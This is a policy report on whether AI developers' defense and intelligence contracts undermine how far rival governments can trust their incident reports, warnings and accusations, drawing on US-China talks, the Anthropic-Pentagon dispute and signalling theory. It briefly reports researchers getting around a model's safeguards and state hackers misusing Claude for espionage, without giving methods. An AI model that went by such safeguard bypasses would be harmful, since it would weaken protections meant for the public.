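# How defense and intelligence ties affect the credibility of AI firms' disclosures abroad

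## What do AI firms disclose, and what do other governments use it for?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish test results when they release a model, describe how criminals and spies have tried to misuse it, and report some of the accidents it causes. In this report, a disclosure is any information that an AI firm gives outsiders about its models, safeguards, incidents or users.

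Private companies build most advanced AI models, so a government that wants to know what another country's best AI can do has to learn much of it from company documents. Many of these companies now hold contracts with their own country's defense and intelligence agencies. A foreign government therefore has to judge whether a document is the firm's own account of its technology or a message that a rival state wanted it to read.

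### Four kinds of disclosure

How foreign readers use a disclosure depends on what the firm asks them to believe. In an *incident report*, a firm admits that its own system failed or caused harm. OpenAI reported that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A *reassurance* is a disclosure that something dangerous is absent, limited or under control. OpenAI added one when it said it had no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients.

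In a *capability warning*, a firm tells outsiders that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's abilities, tests and risks, warned that the model could supply information useful for building weapons. In an *accusation*, a firm blames a foreign state or its firms for misuse, theft or attack. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for cyber espionage.

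Governments use each type of disclosure differently. Capability warnings help them estimate what a rival's armed forces may soon have and decide what their own network defenders should prepare for. Reassurances allow planners to set aside a worst case. Incident reports help with the more urgent question of whether a strange event on a government network was an accident or an attack. Accusations usually go to diplomats, who have to deny them, investigate them or make an accusation in return.

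A government may leave itself unprotected if it wrongly believes a reassurance, or retaliate for an accident if it wrongly dismisses an incident report. A single statement can contain both a reassurance and an incident report, as OpenAI's did. Australian officials could look for traces of the intrusion on their own systems, but a third country, with no access to those systems or to OpenAI's records, would have only what OpenAI and Australia told it.

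### Confidence-building measures and the firms they depend on

States use confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty, to reduce uncertainty about each other's capabilities and intentions. These measures became popular during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists examples such as direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, invitations to foreign observers to watch a military exercise that might otherwise look like preparation for war, agreed rules for how rival navies behave at sea, and the exchanges of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

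Such measures are usually voluntary, and governments can change or drop them easily. That makes them weaker than treaties, but also easier to start between states that distrust each other and easier to adapt to a technology whose abilities often become known only after a developer has trained and tested a model.

The paper by Shoker and colleagues came out of a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Participants came from AI labs, government, universities and civil society, and the paper's contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They settled on seven measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Nearly all of these measures require something that a developer holds.

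| Measure | What it involves | What a developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A direct line for emergencies | Early word that a model has malfunctioned, and an explanation |
| Incident sharing | Exchange of reports on failures and misuse | Records of what the model did and who was using it |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents on a model's abilities, tests and risks | Test results |
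| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks or records that show where a text or image came from | Changes to the model's output |
| Collaborative red teaming | Joint attempts to make a model misbehave | Access to the model |
| Table-top exercises | Rehearsal of a crisis on paper | Technical advice, though governments could manage without it |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchange of test materials and methods | The materials and methods |

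AI is an odd case for arms-control diplomacy because governments depend on developers for information. A navy can tell another navy about its ships because it owns them and commands the crews. An AI developer, however, trains the model, runs the tests and keeps the logs, so its government may know little more than the developer chooses or is required to disclose. Shoker and colleagues therefore concluded that many of the measures would have to involve people outside government, and that either AI labs or governments could carry them out.

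They also saw an advantage in relying on companies. States dislike agreements that expose their national capabilities. The workshop paper argues that research on making a model safe is separate from research on making it more powerful, so a lab can share its safety work without revealing how to build a better model. Labs were already publishing some of that work in 2023.

Safety and capability are distinct, but they are harder to separate in disclosures than in research. Testing whether a model can help design a weapon is safety work, but the result also shows what the model can do. A foreign intelligence service would want that result as much for the information about capability as for the information about safety.

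In 2023 the workshop could treat the developers as outside the state. The paper mentions defense work with foundation models, but the American products it cites came from Palantir and Scale AI, both known military suppliers, not from the labs that would be publishing the system cards.

### The US-China incident channel

Three years later, the United States and China took up part of the workshop's list. During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out the much more contentious subject of American export controls on AI chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it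 accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Beijing accepted within the week. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI seventh of eight results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under the three-sentence item, the two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

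The White House fact sheet has the same three elements but uses a different name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists them as a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a next meeting by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI". News agencies have mostly explained the American term as a new label for AI in general, which would make the difference cosmetic. But if either side ever took it to mean only the most advanced systems, the two governments would have agreed to report different kinds of incidents.

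The Chinese ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The ministry listed this separately from the AI items, and ABC News, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also treated military crisis communications as a separate part of the summit. Two lines of communication may therefore eventually exist, and neither government has explained which one it would use for an accident involving a commercial model used by a military.

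Bessent described some of the American side's expectations on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary had not mentioned testing or human judgment. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

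Through the channel described in the speech, either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Companies own the American models, so an alert from Washington would usually begin as a firm's incident report. US officials would then shorten, check or soften the report before sending it to Beijing as a government statement.

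Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The hour-long meeting took place amid new American limits on AI chips, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Xinhua article does not mention the incident channel.

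Bessent was more definite the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's statement about human control is compatible with that, but it is broader and commits China to less. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks support this claim, and it deserves little weight. According to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said at the same summit that he opposed global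 rules that could stifle AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a session afterwards.

The channel remains mostly a promise. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public statements do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Without named staff, a firm that discovers a problem at night does not know whom its government will contact. Without a threshold for reporting, each side can keep quiet about an embarrassing failure and later claim that it was not reportable. Without agreed steps after an alert, the recipient may ask for logs that the sender's companies regard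 as trade secrets, or may raise the readiness of its own forces.

Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these gaps could lead one side to misread a technical event as an attack. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he expected distrust to hinder even those. Chan's proposal would suit the firms, which already publish such information. It would help less when the other side needs sensitive details to believe an alert.

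### The dispute over government ties

A firm's close ties to one state may make its disclosures look like statements from that state. This report calls such ties national-security entanglement. They include contracts, classified work, shared staff, joint testing and legal duties that connect a firm to its state's defense and intelligence agencies. Entanglement can weaken a firm's perceived independence, meaning how far an outside reader believes that the firm, and not its government, decides what it discloses. Officials can also damage that belief without changing anything a firm publishes. In the CNBC interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent also argued that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese analyst who hears a cabinet secretary describe the labs as part of the country's defenses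 has some reason to read their safety reports with that in mind, although the remark is not evidence that Washington edits what the labs publish.

The same ties may make the firm's statements more enforceable, meaning that someone with power over the firm is more likely to detect and punish a false statement or broken promise. A company that breaks a promise it only posted on its website may risk little more than embarrassment, while one that made the promise to a government customer and let government specialists test its models could lose the contract or face prosecution. People inside the state might also know enough to catch it. If so, these ties give a foreign reader more reason to believe the firm. But the enforcing government is itself a party to the rivalry and may not want to punish a falsehood that helps it. A foreign government that doubts both the enforcer and the firm would need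 verification, a check that does not depend on trusting whoever made the statement, and neither government has publicly attached one to the incident channel.

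## How close are AI developers to their own defense and intelligence agencies?

The leading American AI developers have moved quickly into military work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the work that followed, mainly because of a news organization's lawsuit for contract documents and Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. No comparable record exists for Chinese developers.

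### Contracts and classified work

In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The official announcements gave few details. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the firms agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

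Under all four contracts, the firms may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google also agreed to report on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in both classified and unclassified settings.

The contracts also require "risk forecasting", in which the firms predict the dangers of coming models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". This work overlaps heavily with the firms' public warnings about AI capabilities. A foreign official who reads one of those warnings cannot tell whether the Pentagon received a fuller version months earlier. None of the clauses that The Intercept describes gives the Pentagon a say over what the firms publish, although the redactions leave some doubt. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist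 at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the firms' forecasts so far offered little evidence and stressed risks that suited the firms, such as an AI arms race. If she is right, the forecasts may mislead the Pentagon as much as anyone abroad.

Anthropic had the longest record of defense and intelligence work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. The company also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. In early 2026 the Pentagon began signing wider agreements for its classified networks. By May it had deals with seven firms, not including Anthropic, according to *Pentagon Signs AI Deals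 With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* (Hashim, 2026).

| Developer | 2025 Pentagon contract | Classified military networks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Agreement of 27 February 2026, released with redactions |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Agreement in 2026, text not released |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $200 million | Agreement in 2026, text not released |
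| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Talks on a wider agreement failed in February 2026 |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection | Not among the four | Agreements reported in May 2026 |

Outsiders can struggle to establish what a firm has agreed to, even when they have documents. One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", which would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording and that the document was only a draft. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer had first confirmed it as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract. The matching passage in the February agreement is blacked out, so a foreign reader can rely only on what the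 two parties say.

Classified work also limits what a developer can know. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to Claude, and cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. If Claude contributed to a military accident, Anthropic could not write a reliable incident report, however independent the company was. Any explanation sent through the US-China incident channel would have to come from the Pentagon.

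### Former officials and staff in uniform

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. Nakasone, a retired general, had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release. A year later the US Army commissioned several technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on technology. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer.

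OpenAI's February 2026 agreement goes beyond advice and provides for company engineers to work inside the military. The Intercept quotes a clause under which they may deploy to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These engineers could learn how the military uses the models, something Anthropic says it cannot see from outside. They would presumably have to follow secrecy rules, so OpenAI might know about a failure but be unable to disclose it.

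### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. The military rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The two uses they prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

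In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

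Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

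Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work. The government usually applies the label to firms suspected of ties to adversaries, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

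OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand only hours earlier (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI's only remedy for a violation is to end the contract, an option Anthropic had also assumed it had.

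The government justified the designation mainly with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and because its leadership had questioned one military use of Claude. On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

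Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her that month, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque, and was relying on its lack of "trust" in Anthropic. Lin also noted that officials had been discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and that the NSA had reportedly begun deploying it in April.

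But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. In a 2-1 decision on 25 September, it held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

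Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic continued its civilian business with the government and on 27 October announced a wider partnership with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency.

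### What a foreign government could infer

The dispute gives foreign governments some reason to believe that an American developer can act independently. Anthropic refused a demand from the US military, publicly explained why, and accepted losses that it estimates in the billions of dollars. It then sued the government and won one of two cases. A company willing to do that might also publish a safety finding that the US government would prefer to keep private.

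However, the refusal was narrower than it may look from abroad. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects Americans, while its rules allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. In the statement announcing his refusal, Amodei wrote of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". Beijing could accept that Anthropic makes its own decisions and still regard it as an opponent. That would matter most if Anthropic accused China of something, which it might do without prompting from Washington.

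The government's response supports a more pessimistic inference. In his memo, Michael counted public statements as part of the security risk, so other firms have reason to worry about what they publish. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the California court that the measures threatened to chill professional debate about the technology's dangers. When one of those companies says nothing about a military use of its models, a foreign analyst now has to consider fear as an explanation. Lin's ruling might have eased the worry, but the appeals court found no retaliation on much the same facts.

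I would not read too much into the case as evidence about safety reports.

The two sides fought over how the military could use Claude, and the California court's account contains no order to withhold or change a test result. A foreign government can probably learn more from the punishment than from the refusal, because the punishment changes the incentives of all AI firms, while the refusal is evidence about only one.

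### Control over who may use a model

In June 2026 the government showed that it could also decide who uses a commercial model. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

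The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

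The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented and notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out after the Pentagon dispute. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated remote access to a model as an export, although the department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not one. The letter relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

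On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean a model's tendency to do what its developers or users intend. A foreign customer could reasonably find Lutnick's use of the word alarming.

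OpenAI also accepted limits. On 26 June it began a restricted preview of its GPT-5.6 model, but said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both firms complied with the government while openly criticizing it, which is some evidence that officials were not writing their statements.

The settlement nevertheless brought Anthropic closer to the state. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to give them its threat intelligence reports before publication. These reports describe how criminals and foreign states have misused Claude, so US officials will now see an accusation against a Chinese group before Chinese officials do. This gives US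 officials time to ask for changes, though not a right to edit or block a report.

### Chinese firms and their state

Chinese developers work under a broader legal duty. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. The law requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but there is no public record of a Chinese AI company contesting a request in court.

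American law also lets the government compel companies, sometimes in secret, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how far officials may be willing to go in using these powers. But Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue the defense secretary and obtain the government's internal memo. Outsiders have no similar way to learn when a Chinese firm has resisted its government, so the lack of known refusals does not prove that none occurred.

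China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to move technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has led a central commission on it since 2017. The policy makes cooperation between AI firms and the military more likely, but it does not prove that any particular firm has cooperated.

In June 2026 the Pentagon placed Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, on its list of "Chinese military companies". Alibaba rejected the label and denied taking part in military-civil fusion. The list is based on Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021, which defines the category broadly. A company can qualify as a contributor to military-civil fusion partly through research partnerships with China's industry ministry, which also oversees much civilian technology. The listing therefore does not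 show that Alibaba builds weapons or that the military influences its publications. Because the judgment comes from a rival government, a third country has as much reason to ask for the evidence as it would if Beijing listed OpenAI.

A Section 1260H listing restricts Pentagon contracts with a company because of its alleged links to China's military, while the supply-chain designation that Hegseth gave Anthropic is based on a risk of sabotage. When Duffy wrote, shortly after Hegseth's announcement, the US government had not designated any Chinese AI firm a supply-chain risk.

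Beijing also controls the release of models at home. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. However, Chinese developers have released many of their best models for anyone to download. Foreign specialists can test such a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of its abilities, though they cannot learn from the download who has misused the model or whether the developer has helped an intelligence agency.

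### Which ties could shape a disclosure

A firm's tie to a defense or intelligence agency can affect a disclosure if it lets officials see the statement early, control the facts behind it or punish the firm for making it. Early access mainly affects accusations, and the clearest American example is Anthropic's promise to share threat reports with officials before publication. Classified deployment gives the government control of the facts, so it does the most damage to the credibility of incident reports about military uses.

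A government's power to restrict a model affects both the warnings and the reassurances developers give about its capabilities. The June order followed a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, so developers have learned that they may suddenly lose their foreign customers if evidence of danger emerges. That gives them a reason to play down weaknesses. Anthropic described the Amazon finding as minor, but supported this by showing that several older models could do the same thing, which outsiders with access to those models could check.

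Under the secrecy duty in China's National Intelligence Law, a company that had helped an intelligence agency could not lawfully disclose it, so outsiders similarly could not tell from its denial whether it had. American firms that receive secret orders can face the same problem.

Many of the other ties give the government no obvious way to influence what a firm publishes. Selling Claude to civilian agencies, running seminars for officers and holding a reserve commission all show that a company is on good terms with its government, but none of them lets an official review a draft. The contracts are also small. Anthropic's was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from its ability to scare off other customers,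 which it would have had with any developer that sells to military contractors.

Nakasone's position is harder to classify. His committee can delay a model's release, so it may see test results before the public does. But he has retired from government service, and there is no public evidence that he has used his seat to change what OpenAI discloses.

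## Why would a firm's ties to one government weaken its word with another?

A foreign official who cannot check an AI firm's statement has to ask why the firm wants people to believe it. Often the firm wants to attract customers and investors or to win lenient regulation. A firm that works for its country's defense and intelligence agencies may also share their aims or fear displeasing them, so the official has to consider what those agencies want a rival to believe. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have worked out when a speaker with mixed motives can still inform a listener.

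### When the reader cannot check the claim

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it affects the speaker only through how listeners respond. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job for an able person and an easier one for someone less able. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her without proof. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer cannot easily monitor her work, she wants it whatever her ability and would claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

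An AI developer can have reason to tell foreigners the truth about one risk and to mislead them about another. Suppose its model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use all over the world. Criminals could exploit the flaw in any country, so the developer wants foreign hospitals to know the truth about it. Now suppose a foreign government asks whether the model could break into its military networks, and the military of the developer's home country is a customer. The developer may want to say no even if the answer is yes.

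Most cases fall somewhere in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who wants the receiver to believe something a little different from the truth. A firm might know how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and want a foreign government to believe a figure that is higher by an amount *b*. The government might try to subtract *b* from the firm's claim, but the firm would expect this and add it back, so the government learns nothing from an exact figure. The firm can still communicate by naming a broad range, such as "low" or "high". If the ranges are wide enough, moving up to the next one would be a bigger exaggeration than the firm wants. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

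As *b* grows, the firm has fewer believable messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, works through a simple case in which every level of safety is equally likely beforehand and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. If θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the boundaries between the ranges, then θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. With the first boundary at 0 and the last at 1, the formula gives these results:

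| How much the firm wants to exaggerate (*b*) | The most detailed messages a reader can believe |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | Two ranges: 0 to 0.30, and 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

The ranges are widest at the safe end. When *b* is 0.10, a report of "high" safety means the model is somewhere in the top 70% of the scale, while "low" means it is in the bottom 30%. Readers therefore learn more from a firm that leans toward reassurance when it reports bad news than when it reports good news.

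In these terms, a government contract weakens a firm's word if it increases *b*, and whether it does depends on the subject. A contract for logistics software probably does not change what a firm wants Beijing to believe about a biological-weapons test, but work on offensive hacking could well change what it wants Beijing to believe about hacking. The theory also assumes that both sides know the size of *b*. A foreign official reading heavily redacted Pentagon contracts does not, and may guess too high.

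Publishing its testing rules in advance would do little to help a firm convince a rival government that could count the firm's passes and failures but could not confirm which model earned which. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) examines a sender who announces such a rule but can secretly reassign results, as long as the overall mix of good and bad results is what the rule would produce. If the sender's and receiver's incentives are directly opposed, no information gets through.

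### When the reader can check the claim

Bias does much less damage when a sender can hide information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of research to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981.

Suppose a trusted inspector gives every model a safety grade from 1 to 5, and each firm may publish its certificate or keep it private. Firms with a 5 publish, so readers know that the silent firms have at most a 4. A firm with a 4 then publishes too, to avoid looking like a 3. This continues down the scale until only firms with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing, and readers assume that any silent firm has a 1. Even a firm that took all its orders from its government would therefore have to publish a grade of 4.

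Milgrom and John Roberts added in 1986 that a single interested party can be enough to inform a reader who knows what the party could have disclosed and which conclusion it favors. A less sophisticated reader generally needs to hear from competing parties, and even then may not learn everything.

AI disclosures often fail to meet the conditions for this result, partly because outsiders cannot check many of the claims. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information that would prove a system harmless may also expose trade secrets, users' private data or security weaknesses. Access to a public model does not let foreign specialists inspect the logs behind an incident report or the evidence linking a user account to an intelligence service.

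Readers also need to be able to infer something from a firm's silence. In the inspector example they can, because they know that every firm has a certificate and is free to publish it. National-security work undermines both assumptions. Anthropic may be silent about a military accident only because it cannot see how the military uses Claude, and OpenAI may be silent because secrecy rules bind its engineers. A rival would often be wrong to assume the worst when these firms say nothing, but assuming the best would make it easy to fool.

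Readers also have to be skeptical of silence, and people often are not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose a true number. Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Governments rarely get such feedback about a rival's AI models, because they may never learn what a firm left out. Intelligence analysts are presumably more suspicious than experimental subjects, though they could then read too much into silence.

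Finally, the government reading a firm's disclosures may have only a few options. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), a seller with a very good product may be content to let the customer think it is only adequate, as long as the customer buys. A foreign ministry that can only approve or ban an AI product is in the customer's position, so the developer needs to show enough to win approval and has no reason to reveal the rest.

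### Statements against interest

A biased source can be more useful than a neutral one when it says something it would rather not say. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may seek out biased advice even when it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a leader has good reason to expect trouble when an adviser who nearly always favors a policy recommends against it.

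Bias can greatly weaken an adviser's reassurances. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A biased adviser always calls a safe model safe, but also calls a dangerous model safe four times out of five. If this adviser says the model is safe, the reader's confidence that it is safe rises only from 50% to about 56%. If the adviser says it is dangerous, the reader can be certain of it, because this adviser never raises a false alarm. A neutral adviser who is right nine times out of ten would leave the reader 90% sure in either case.

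Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, reached a related conclusion, that a government is more likely to believe a warning from a mediator who favors its side. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig favored Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so it had little reason to invent such a threat, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. In a 2002 draft of the paper, Kydd argued that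 NATO had wanted a mediator who was biased against it, because Serbia would not have believed anyone else.

Two episodes cannot prove the theory, and Kydd cites another scholar who doubts that Russia still sided with Milosevic or that the threat of invasion mattered. In Kydd's mathematical model, a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a war is not credible either, because the mediator can make both sides more willing to compromise by telling each that the other is ready to fight. Likewise, an AI firm with no military customers might understate a danger to calm two nervous governments, so independence from the state removes only one of the reasons to doubt its reassurances.

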